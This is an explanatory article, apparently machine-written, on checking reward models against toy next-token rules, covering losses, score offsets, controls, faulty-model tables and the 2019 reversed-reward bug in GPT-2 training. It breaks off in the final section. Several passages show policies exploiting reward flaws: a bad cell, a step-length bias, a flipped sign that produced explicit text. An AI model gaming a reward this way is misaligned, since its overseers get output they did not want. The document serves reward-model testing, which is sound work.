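# Testing a learned reward model on toy token sequences with a known rule

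## Reward models, next-token rules and what a sign means

A reward model is a neural network that takes in text and returns one number, which should be higher for better text. Developers use reward models to train language models, and researchers call a language model trained this way the policy. A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, called the context or prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The token or tokens that follow the context are the continuation. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn.

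The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three training steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model, now called the policy, towards higher scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports using about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. The prompts in the third step had no human labels. At that stage the reward model's scores replace human judgment, so an error in them, such as a reversed sign, directly affects what the policy learns.

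The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a small linear layer that has a single output. The resulting model accepts any string of tokens, so a developer can try it on short artificial strings before the third step begins.

### A rule as an answer key

A simple rule for a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, is that after any three tokens, the fourth must repeat the first. After B D A, the correct continuation is B, and the other three tokens are wrong. A one-line program can label every continuation as correct or incorrect, so a developer can generate thousands of contexts and train a reward model on both kinds of continuation. A sign check then tests whether the model scores correct continuations in fresh contexts above zero and incorrect ones below zero.

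Human preference data have no such answer key. The reward models trained by Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labelers in their training set 72.4 percent of the time, and those labelers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. When such a model disagrees with a label, the model may be wrong, or another labeler might have made the opposite choice. When a known rule determines the labels, every disagreement is an error by the model or a bug in the surrounding code.

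Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a suite of small tasks on this principle for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate demonstrations. They compare the tasks to unit tests in software, which are less realistic than a test of the whole system but are fast, reliable and able to isolate a fault. In one task, the learner sees fifty numbers and earns reward for naming the half with the larger sum. For the method that learns from preferences, they generated the comparisons from the true reward, so the labels contained no human noise. That method did poorly on a task that gave reward only after ten correct choices in a row, which suggested weak exploration. Its returns on that task rose when they added random actions to the behaviour used for the comparisons. In a large realistic environment, this weakness would have been hard to distinguish from many other faults.

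No standard protocol appears to exist for testing a learned reward model on sequences with a known next-token rule. Relevant methods are scattered across work on preference learning, imitation learning and mathematical reasoning. A good part of the difficulty is deciding what "zero" means.

### The two training losses

Most reward models learn from pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. Write r⁺ for the score of the preferred continuation and r⁻ for the score of the other:

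P(preferred one wins) = exp(r⁺) / (exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r⁺) gives σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

pairwise loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred continuation scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. In a toy task, the correct continuation serves as the preferred one. Lambert notes that some papers call a model trained on correct and incorrect pairs an "outcome reward model", though it remains an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

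The alternative treats each continuation by itself. It carries a label z, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the network's score s passes through the same logistic function to give a probability of being correct:

binary cross-entropy = −[z log σ(s) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(s))]

Here a correct continuation does not have to be paired with an incorrect one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that either approach works because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They compared the two over more than 12,000 training runs. For a sign check, the choice matters more than their argument suggests, because only one of the two losses constrains where zero lies.

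### The constant that the pairwise loss leaves free

Adding the same number c to both scores in a pair leaves the probability, the loss and its gradient unchanged, because (r⁺ + c) − (r⁻ + c) equals r⁺ − r⁻. The number may differ from context to context, as long as both continuations in each pair share a context. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities. A perfectly trained pairwise model could therefore score every continuation of one context around +40 and every continuation of another around −40.

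The sign of such a raw score therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero. Because their loss was "invariant to shifts in reward", Ouyang and colleagues added a bias that gave the labelers' demonstrations a mean score of 0 before they trained the policy. One bias for all prompts sets the overall level but does not change any offsets between prompts. Comparisons between responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would determine those offsets and leave only one constant, shared by all prompts, undetermined. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 question-and-answer text, holds that a lone Bradley-Terry score is not a probability of being correct, and that anyone who needs such a probability must add a calibration step.

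With binary cross-entropy, however, adding the same constant to every score changes the loss. If a correct continuation scores 2 and an incorrect one −2, each has a loss of 0.13. Adding 3 to both scores changes the losses to 0.01 and 1.31, so training would push the scores back down.

The literature relies mostly on two measures, both of which are unaffected by any shift in the scores. The margin is the score of the correct continuation minus that of the incorrect one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half, so a model that gives everything the same score gets 0.5. The paper also defines a stricter standard, a verifier with margin δ, which must score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one for the same prompt. *From Approximation to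 Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends using held-out pairwise accuracy together with calibration and downstream behaviour, rather than reading the raw score as an absolute value. *Reward Model Training Demo*, a teaching page with a toy model whose labels come from a hidden rule, displays pair accuracy and average margin side by side. Both are useful because a high average margin can hide errors. For example, margins of 5, 5 and −1 average 3, even though the model scores the incorrect continuation higher in one of the three pairs.

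The size of a margin is hard to interpret in a toy task. Human judges disagree, so the best-fitting margin is finite and matches their rate of disagreement. A rule picks the correct continuation every time, and σ is below 1 at any finite margin, so the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. A margin of 8 instead of 4 may only reflect longer training.

### What the policy does with the scores

In the third training step developers do not simply maximise the score. They subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before reward training. The quantity to maximise is

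average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

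This problem has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the context, y is the continuation, and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all continuations. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier context B D A, suppose a reward model gives B a score of −0.5, A −1.5, C −2.5 and D −3.5, and the reference policy gives each token a probability of 25 percent. The optimal policy then chooses the correct token, B, 46 percent of the time with β = 2, 64 percent with β = 1 and 98 percent with β = 0.25. A smaller β penalises departures from the reference policy less, so the optimal policy puts more of its probability on the highest-scoring token. The odds of B against A are the reference odds times exp(margin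 / β), where the margin is B's score minus A's. The margin of 1 in this example multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 55 when β is 0.25. If the reward model had scored A above B by the same margin, the policy with the small β would have favoured the wrong token just as strongly. A token with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score.

Sun and colleagues claim that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly, which is true for picking the best of several samples but not for optimizing a policy under a KL penalty. In the formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the policy changes even though the order stays the same.

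Adding a constant c to every score for a context, however, does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies the top of the fraction and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c / β), which cancels. It can still affect training, as Rafailov and colleagues point out that without a suitable offset the training signal can become noisy enough to make learning unstable. A sign check must distinguish a reversal from a shift. Multiplying all scores by −1 reverses every margin and trains the policy towards wrong answers, while subtracting 10 from all scores may make every score negative but does no harm at the optimum. A check that looks only at raw signs could raise an alarm over the shift, and if the offset is large enough, it could give the same reading before and after a reversal.

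### Four places to put the zero

In a model trained with binary cross-entropy, a score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, because σ(0) = 0.5. A positive score therefore means that the model gives the continuation a better than even chance of being correct. The scores also depend on the proportion of correct examples in the training data. If three in four examples are wrong, as they are when the four tokens appear equally often, a network that has learned only that proportion gives every token a score of −1.10. The sign is then right for every wrong token, and so for 75 percent of all tokens, without the network having learned the rule. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples removes this effect.

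For a pairwise model, the zero can be set halfway between the two scores. One continuation is then positive and the other negative by construction, so the check only tests which one is positive. Statisticians do something similar for larger sets. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all item scores to sum to zero, because the model would otherwise leave their overall level undetermined.

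**The log-ratio to a reference policy.** Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The left side is positive exactly when reward training makes a continuation more probable than it was before. Rafailov and colleagues compute rewards from a trained language model in this way, which makes the language model an implicit reward model. For an explicit reward model, which has its own output layer, one can compute β log Z(x) and subtract it. This is easy for four tokens but takes a lot of computation for full responses, because the sum runs over every possible text.

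One can also subtract the average score that a stated policy obtains in the same context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a version of this, subtracting a running mean, among its remedies for the weaknesses of Bradley-Terry rewards. For single steps in a longer sequence, the equivalent is the advantage, which *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) writes as the expected result after taking a given action minus the expected result from the state before it. A positive advantage means that the action's expected result is better than the policy's average from that state.

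The scores from the example above show how much the four can differ. The log-ratio column assumes β = 1, and the last two columns assume a policy that gives each token a probability of 25 percent.

| Continuation of B D A | 50 percent point (raw score) | Midpoint of the pair | Log-ratio to the reference | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | −0.5 | +0.5 to +1.5 | +0.95 | +1.5 |
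| A | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 | +0.5 |
| C | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.05 | −0.5 |
| D | −3.5 | −1.5 | −2.05 | −1.5 |
| Sign check | fails on B | passes | passes | fails on A |

The model's pairwise accuracy is perfect here, with margins of 1, 2 and 3. But it fails as a classifier, because it assigns the correct token only a 38 percent probability of being correct. It also fails when scores are measured relative to the policy's average, because token A is wrong but scores above that average, which makes its relative score positive.

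The same reward model can pass or fail these checks depending on β and the policy. With β = 2, the log-ratio for A rises to +0.20 and that check fails as well, because β log Z(x) falls from the highest score when β is tiny to the reference policy's average score when β is very large. If the policy improves until it picks B 70 percent of the time and each other token 10 percent, its average score becomes −1.1, A's score relative to that average falls to −0.4, and the check against the average passes. If the policy always picks B, B's score relative to the average is exactly zero. A report that a reward model "gets the sign right" is therefore incomplete unless it states which zero it uses. It also needs to give β and the reference policy if the zero is β log Z(x), or the policy that supplies the average if the zero is an average score.

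### Scores for sequences and scores for tokens

The examples so far give each continuation one score, and the usual Bradley-Terry model likewise gives a full response one score, read at the last token. Other reward models also produce scores before the end of the response, and Lambert distinguishes them by what they predict. An outcome reward model estimates at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and is trained with the final label copied onto all tokens. A process reward model scores each reasoning step. A value function estimates the future result if a specified policy continues from the current point.

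Per-position labels and outcome labels can give the same token opposite signs. Suppose the rule repeats B D A, so the correct continuation after B D A is B D A again, but the policy writes B C A. Per-position labels mark the three tokens correct, incorrect, correct. An outcome label marks all three incorrect, including the first B, which was right. A negative score on that B would be an error in a reward model trained on per-position labels, but the correct output for one trained on outcome labels.

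The constant also becomes a problem again when a reward model scores each token. Adding c to every token's score changes the total for a response of T tokens by c × T. That amount depends on the length of the response, so it no longer cancels when responses of different lengths are compared. A positive c favors longer responses, and a negative c favors shorter ones.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how the sign of the reward affects imitation learning when the reward comes from a classifier trained to separate an expert's steps from the policy's own. One common formula converts the classifier's output into a reward that is never negative. In their three-state example, the expert reaches the goal in two steps, while a detour returns to the start and repeats the first step before finishing. The direct route yields a reward of about 0.77 and the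 detour about 1.06, so a policy that maximises this reward takes the detour. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, so the policy does better by ending the episode as early as it can.

Freire and colleagues built two tests from this observation. In both, the learner can continue or stop, but each step is worth +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Two implementations of the same imitation algorithm matched the expert on the first test and did worse than random on the second, while a third had the opposite bias. A developer who ran only the test that suited an implementation's bias would have seen an excellent result.

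Language models show the same sensitivity. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports on training with a process reward model that subtracted the average reward of other responses from each step's reward. Among responses with equal total rewards, this baseline penalised those with more steps more heavily. The policy eventually wrote a single very long step, which left a step-by-step judge with nothing to compare. A next-token check with one token per context fixes the length at one, so a constant cannot distort it in this way. For the same reason, the check cannot show whether the scores would favour long or short responses once training adds them up.

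## A complete check on a counting sequence

In this constructed example, the vocabulary is the ten digits, each a single token, and the next token is always the previous one plus 1, modulo 10. So 8 follows 7, and 0 follows 9. The scores are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to check, and no network produced them.

With ten possible last tokens and ten candidates for the next one, the rule can be written as a table of 100 cells. Each row lists one correct continuation and nine wrong ones for one last token.

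### Data, training and scores

A short program writes a counting sequence from each of the ten starting digits at every length from one to five tokens, which gives 50 contexts. The developer sets aside ten for the check: "0", "5", "2 3", "7 8", "9 0 1", "4 5 6", "1 2 3 4", "6 7 8 9", "8 9 0 1 2" and "3 4 5 6 7". Each digit starts one of these ten contexts and ends one, and each length occurs twice. The remaining 40 are for training.

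The held-out contexts are new strings, but each digit that ends one of them also ends four of the training contexts. This overlap is deliberate, because the digits are arbitrary symbols to the network. If the developer held out every context that ends in 7, no training example would show which token should score well there, and a failure in that row would be little evidence of a fault in the training code. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, faced a related problem when they trained small transformers to count up to 50 and tested them on counts from 51 to 100. They had to introduce the higher number tokens in some other way first, because otherwise they could not have told whether a model failed on the unfamiliar counts or the unfamiliar symbols.

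Each training context appears once with each of the ten digits, which makes 400 labelled examples, 40 correct and 360 wrong. Training uses binary cross-entropy and gives each correct example nine times the weight of a wrong one, so that the imbalance does not pull the scores below zero.

After training, the reward model scores all ten digits after each held-out context, filling each of the 100 cells once. The developer compares the sign of each score with the rule and should count the correct and wrong cells separately, because a model that gives every token a negative score still has the right sign in 90 of the 100 cells. Margins are measured between the correct cell in each row and each of the nine wrong ones, which gives 90 pairs. The developer should report the lowest margin as well as the average.

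The signs of the scores can reveal a fault that the margins don't. Suppose all ten scores after 7 are 5 points too high. If correct tokens should score +2 and wrong ones −2, then 8 scores +7 and the other nine digits score +3. This shift changes neither the margins nor the optimal policy. But a developer might also use the scores to select training data across contexts. The ten highest scores in the table would then all come from the row after 7, where nine of the ten continuations are wrong. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured a similar effect in full-size reward models. The researchers subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, and then kept the top-scoring 30 percent of a pool of responses. The average helpfulness of the kept responses fell for all six open reward models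 in the main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

A small demonstration by Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, comes close to this kind of check. They generated 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half with an adjective from a toxic list and half with one from a non-toxic list. They then recovered a reward model from the outputs of a language model they had trained to avoid the toxic words. Classifying the sentences by their recovered reward gave a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, or about 100 errors. They judged this a success because they were testing whether a hidden reward can be recovered at all. In a check on training code with a known rule, each error would need an explanation.

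### Controls

A good score on the table is evidence about the training only if a model without that training does badly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this kind of comparison well known. It studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision, and found that some depended on neither the network nor the data.

The simplest control for the counting check is the same network before training. If its scores are effectively random, its pairwise accuracy averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between random initialisations. The spread is that wide because the nine pairs in a row share one correct cell, so a low score for that cell can make all nine comparisons wrong. One untrained model could therefore plausibly score 62 percent by chance, but an average of 62 percent over twenty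 untrained models would suggest that the scoring code leaks the answer, for example by always listing the correct token first and resolving ties in its favour.

The developer trains a second network with the same full procedure but with shuffled labels. For each of the 40 training contexts, the program marks a random digit as correct. The developer has to judge this network on the held-out contexts, because its training accuracy may be excellent. Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that image classifiers can fit random labels perfectly with unchanged training settings, while their error on new images from ten classes rises to 90 percent, the rate expected from guessing. On the held-out counting contexts, the shuffled network should score around 50 percent of pairs, with the same wide spread as the untrained network. *Looking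 deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) warns that training on shuffled labels can take extremely long for large models, but with 400 examples it takes almost no time.

How the program shuffles makes a large difference. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as part of speech from a network's internal states. It introduces control tasks, in which each word type gets one random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The equivalent here is a random table of successors, the same in training and in the check, in which, say, 7 is always followed by 2 and 2 always by 9. A network can learn such a table and will then do well on held-out contexts too.

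*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual summary of such a comparison, selectivity, as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Selectivity in the counting check would probably be close to zero, since ten arbitrary successors are about as easy to learn as ten consecutive ones. That would be a bad sign for a probe, but here it limits what we can conclude from a pass. A pass means that the code can teach a reward model ten associations with the right sign, and is no evidence that the network has learned to add.

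Any control a developer uses should differ from the real run only in its labels. In one experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the base model, training data, optimiser, number of updates and random seeds the same, and permuted only the prompts' average ratings. The larger of their two models selected responses rated 0.11 points higher with the correct averages than with the permuted ones. The gap was positive for all five seeds, which makes it hard to attribute to a lucky run.

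### Four faulty models

In the table below, the sound model gives every correct cell +2 and every wrong cell −2. The other rows show four models with known faults. Ties count as half.

| Model | Correct cells above zero | Wrong cells below zero | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Labels swapped | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Ignores the context | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
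| Learned the position | 1 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| One bad cell | 10 of 10 | 89 of 90 | 89 of 90 |

**Swapped labels.** This model's pairwise accuracy is zero, which requires learning the rule as well as an accuracy of 100 percent does, so a sign is wrong somewhere in the code. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy under its reward would pick the correct token 0.2 percent of the time. The fault is easy to see if the answer key comes from separate code. If the check imports the training script's faulty labelling function, the model will match the labels in every cell and pass. The check should also call the reward function at the point where the policy's training code calls it, because a sign reversed after the reward model computes its scores would not show up in those scores.

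A model that **ignores context** gives each digit the same score whatever came before. Each digit is the correct answer in exactly one row, so the model ranks any two digits correctly in one row and incorrectly in another, and its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50 percent. The signs in the table are for the case where the developer forgot the ninefold weight, so the model gives every digit a score of about −2.20 instead of zero.

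An incomplete set of pairs can hide the problem. If the program always used 0 as the wrong token, a model that just penalized 0 would rank every pair correctly. The adjective test of Joselowitz and colleagues could not reveal this fault, because an adjective on the toxic list counts as toxic whatever entity it describes.

Full-size reward models sometimes come close to this fault. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from the input of reward models that judge solutions to mathematics problems. When one such model picked the best of 16 sampled solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5 percent with the question and 66.1 percent without it, compared with 64.4 percent with no selection. However, replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question did. So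 the models do use the question when it is there, apparently to check whether the solution fits it. A worked solution probably repeats enough of the question for the model to judge the solution without it.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found contrary evidence for a different use of the context. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlation between the models' average scores and the average human ratings across prompts fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The counting task avoids these complications because a single digit carries no information about the context it should follow.

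If every training sequence began at 0, a network could learn position instead of the rule. A context of three tokens would always be "0 1 2", and the correct next token would always be 3, so the network could satisfy every label by counting the tokens and ignoring the digits. Held-out sequences would not reveal the fault, because they would also begin at 0. A sequence that starts at 4 would, because the correct token after "4 5 6" is 7, but the network would give +2 to 3 and −2 to 7.

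On the ten held-out contexts, only one of which starts at 0, the position model has the right sign in 82 cells and the right order in half of the pairs. The model that ignores the context has the same pairwise accuracy, but the two respond differently when the context changes. If the developer changes the digits and keeps the length, neither model's scores change. If the developer also changes the length, only the position model's scores change.

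Chang and Bisk varied the starting number in some of their tasks to discourage a fixed mapping from input position to output. In another task, they trained transformers to count identical symbols modulo 10 in sequences of 50 symbols. With one way of encoding position, a two-layer model was 100 percent accurate on sequences of that length but 8.2 percent accurate at positions 51 to 100, which it had not seen in training. Guessing would give about 10 percent.

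A control can also reveal the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict from a language model's internal states whether an attempt will succeed. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position to measure how much a probe gains from position alone. A probe that had learned only position would score just as well after the shuffle. The real probes beat their controls by 0.28 and 0.26 on average in two language models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For counting sequences that all start at 0, the same shuffle would change no labels, because all contexts of a given length are identical. The developer could therefore see, before training anything, that the data cannot separate position from the rule.

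### What one bad cell does to a policy

The last model in the table is correct except that it gives token 2 after 7 a score of +2.5. Its sign accuracy is 99 percent, it orders 89 of 90 pairs correctly, and its average margin is 3.95 instead of 4. These would be excellent results in most evaluations.

If the reference policy is uniform over the ten digits, β is 0.25, and each token is optimised without regard to later ones, the probability of a token is proportional to exp(score / 0.25). After 7, the bad token, 2, has a weight of exp(10), or about 22,026, and the correct token has a weight of exp(8), or about 2,981. The other eight digits have weights close to zero. The policy therefore picks 2 with probability 22,026 / 25,007, or 88 percent.

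A correct continuation of ten tokens contains every digit once, so the policy has to choose a token after 7 exactly once, wherever the continuation starts. It almost always gets the other nine choices right. The whole continuation is correct about 12 percent of the time.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After 7, policy picks 2 (wrong) | 88.1% | 59.0% |
| After 7, policy picks 8 (correct) | 11.9% | 35.8% |
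| After any other digit, policy picks the correct token | 99.9999% | 85.8% |
| Ten tokens in a row correct | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Ten tokens in a row correct, with the bad cell repaired | 99.999% | 21.7% |

With β = 1, the policy stays closer to the uniform reference and chooses the bad cell less often. It also makes more ordinary mistakes after the other nine digits, so its ten-token continuations are correct even less often. Compared with the repaired model, which is a fairer baseline, the bad cell cuts the success rate by a factor of about 8 when β is 0.25 and by a factor of 2.4 when β is 1. Weaker optimisation reduces the damage from this one error, but the policy also follows the correct scores less closely.

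Optimising the total score of all ten tokens would worsen the problem for some starting points. After the wrong step from 7 to 2, the policy can count up to 7 again and receive the extra half point a second time. Starting right after 7, the sequence "2 3 4 5 6 7 2 3 4 5" scores 21 points, while the correct sequence scores 20. With β = 0.25, the policy would produce the correct sequence 1.6 percent of the time.

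### Samples and full enumeration

If one of 100 cells is bad, a developer who tests 50 cells drawn at random, with repeats allowed, misses it with probability 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. Drawing 50 different cells lowers this to 50 percent. Finding the bad cell with 95 percent probability takes 299 random draws with repeats, whereas scoring all 100 cells once is certain to find it.

When a task has too many cases to enumerate, a sample with no failures still gives an upper limit on the share of faulty cases. If a share p of cases is faulty, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers have long used it, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it, for samples above 30, when a drug is claimed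 to be safe because no patient in a trial came to harm. Fifty tests without a failure put the upper limit at 6 percent, which is compatible with the bad cell's true share of 1 percent.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the bound also applies to subgroups, such as age and sex groups in drug trials. n then counts only the tests in the subgroup. Among 300 random cells, about 30 belong to the row after 7, so if all 300 pass, the limit is 1 percent for the whole table but 10 percent for that row. The row matters more than the overall average because, in this example, an error in 1 percent of the cells ruined 88 percent of the ten-token continuations.

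The rule of three holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. Counting sequences that start at 0 and have at most five tokens end in 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so a developer could draw a million of them without testing what follows 7.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, found a gap of this kind in trained language models. Their sequences consist of instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The digit after a read instruction must repeat the one most recently written. Transformers trained on sequences in which about 80 percent of the instructions were "ignore" could appear perfect on new sequences of the same kind, but they made occasional errors when that share was 98 or 10 percent. The error rate varied between random seeds and even between points in a single training run. An older recurrent network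 made no errors in any of 100 runs, so the task was learnable.

Liu and colleagues count any accuracy below 100 percent as a fault because small errors multiply when a larger computation uses the same operation many times. Their published test data include 16,000 ordinary sequences, 160,000 with very few reads and writes, and 4,000 with very many. Finding no errors on the 16,000 ordinary sequences would limit the error rate for that kind to about 0.02 percent, but would not limit it for the other two kinds.

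The 100-cell table is a complete check only if the reward model's score depends on the last token alone. A network reads the whole context, so its scores after "3 4 5 6 7" might differ from those after "6 7". Scoring every digit after each of the 50 counting contexts takes 500 cells. This still leaves out contexts that contain mistakes. A policy that wrongly picks 2 after 7 has to continue from "6 7 2", which no counting sequence contains. Neither the training data nor the check includes such a context, although 3 is still the correct next digit under the rule. There are 111,110 strings of one to five digits, so scoring every digit after each of them takes 1.1 million evaluations. A small network can do this quickly, and the result would cover every mistake the policy could make within that length.

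### Choosing a rule that separates the solution from shortcuts

Counting by one is a good first check because a failure almost always means the code is broken. It is a weak test of whether a reward model uses its context well, since a table of ten token pairs solves it. Chang and Bisk found that their models learned to recite the numbers up to 100 perfectly from such pairs, but that this did not enable them to count more than 50 objects.

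A shortcut is a rule that differs from the intended one but gives the same answers on the cases at hand. Before training, a developer can write the likely shortcuts as small programs and run them on the test contexts. If a shortcut passes, the contexts need to change.

| Intended rule | Shortcut that can pass | Contexts or wrong tokens that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token plus 1 | Count the tokens, if every sequence starts at 0 | Sequences with other starting digits |
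| Repeat the first of three tokens | Prefer any token that occurs in the context | Wrong tokens taken from the context |
| List the tokens without duplicates | Copy the input | Inputs with duplicates |
| Sum of the last two tokens, modulo 10 | Use the last token only, if the two are always consecutive | Last two tokens drawn independently |
| 1 if the number of ones is odd, otherwise 0 | Memorise the answer for each common count | Equal numbers of contexts for every count |

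Copying rules work with any vocabulary, but a poor choice of wrong tokens can spoil the test. With 32,000 tokens, a randomly chosen wrong token is almost never one of the three in the context, so a model that rewards any token already in the context will rank nearly every pair correctly. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022) provides similar rules in 18 simple sequence tasks, modelled on basic Python functions and written to study what language models gain from artificial training data. One task copies the input and another removes repeated tokens, so that "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". The two tasks have the same answer whenever the input has no repeats, so a test made up of such inputs would not show which task a model had learned.

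A rule that depends on two tokens requires the model to use more of its context. If the correct continuation is the sum of the last two digits modulo 10, then 7 follows "3 4" and 1 follows "8 3". As long as the program draws the two digits independently, the last one alone gives no information about the answer, and a model that uses only that digit orders exactly half of the comparison pairs correctly. The table grows to 100 contexts and 1,000 cells, still few enough to score in full. This rule also allows a harder split than counting does, because the developer can hold out 20 of the 100 digit pairs, and a network that has only memorised the other 80 will have no stored answer for them.

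The advantage disappears when the digits are consecutive. After "3 4" the sum is 7 and after "4 5" it is 9, so the last digit again determines the answer.

Parity, the last rule in the table, makes the answer depend on every token, because changing any single digit from 0 to 1 reverses it. Parity is harder to learn, so a failure may reflect the limits of the network rather than a bug in the code. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) suggests that transformers may solve parity with a shortcut, counting the ones and then reducing the count modulo 2, which would explain why they struggle with counts that were rare in training. Random test strings would seldom include those counts. Only about one in 780 random strings of 20 binary digits has three ones or fewer, so a test set needs to include such strings on purpose.

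## The reversed reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 training in 2019

A reward model can pass every test on the counting table and still train the policy towards wrong answers if the code connecting them reverses a sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happened at OpenAI. Researchers there were training GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, to continue excerpts from books in a positive tone. Labelers provided data for the reward model by picking the happiest of four continuations of each excerpt. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive.

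A refactor, which should reorganise code without changing its behaviour, reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this "would usually produce incoherent text", but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language while it optimised for negative sentiment. It soon produced only sexually explicit continuations, even when the excerpt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented it by allowing any labeler to halt the training. OpenAI's announcement of 19 September 2019, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, gives nearly the same account, and neither text includes the faulty line of code.

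A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because a policy trained on the reversed reward would have learned more reliably to produce text that labelers reject. In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels throughout policy training and retrained the reward model 19 times. With the sign reversed, those extra labels would only have made the policy's output worse.

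### The four combinations of signs

In the notation used above, the policy was supposed to maximise the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the policy and the average of the second term is the KL penalty. Each of the two terms can have the right or the wrong sign, which gives four combinations.

Suppose a policy has three possible continuations. Under the reference policy, a cheerful one and an unpleasant one each have a probability of 49.5 percent, and a string of gibberish has 1 percent. Their scores are +1, −1 and 0, and β is 1. When the KL term is a penalty, the earlier formula gives the optimal policy. When its sign is reversed, the policy is rewarded for moving away from the reference policy, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on one continuation. The reversed term then adds log(1 / 0.01), or 4.6 points, if that continuation is the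 gibberish, because it is rare under the reference policy, but only 0.7 if it is either of the fluent ones.

| Quantity maximised | Cheerful | Unpleasant | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − β KL (intended) | 87.5% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| −r − β KL | 11.8% | 87.5% | 0.7% |
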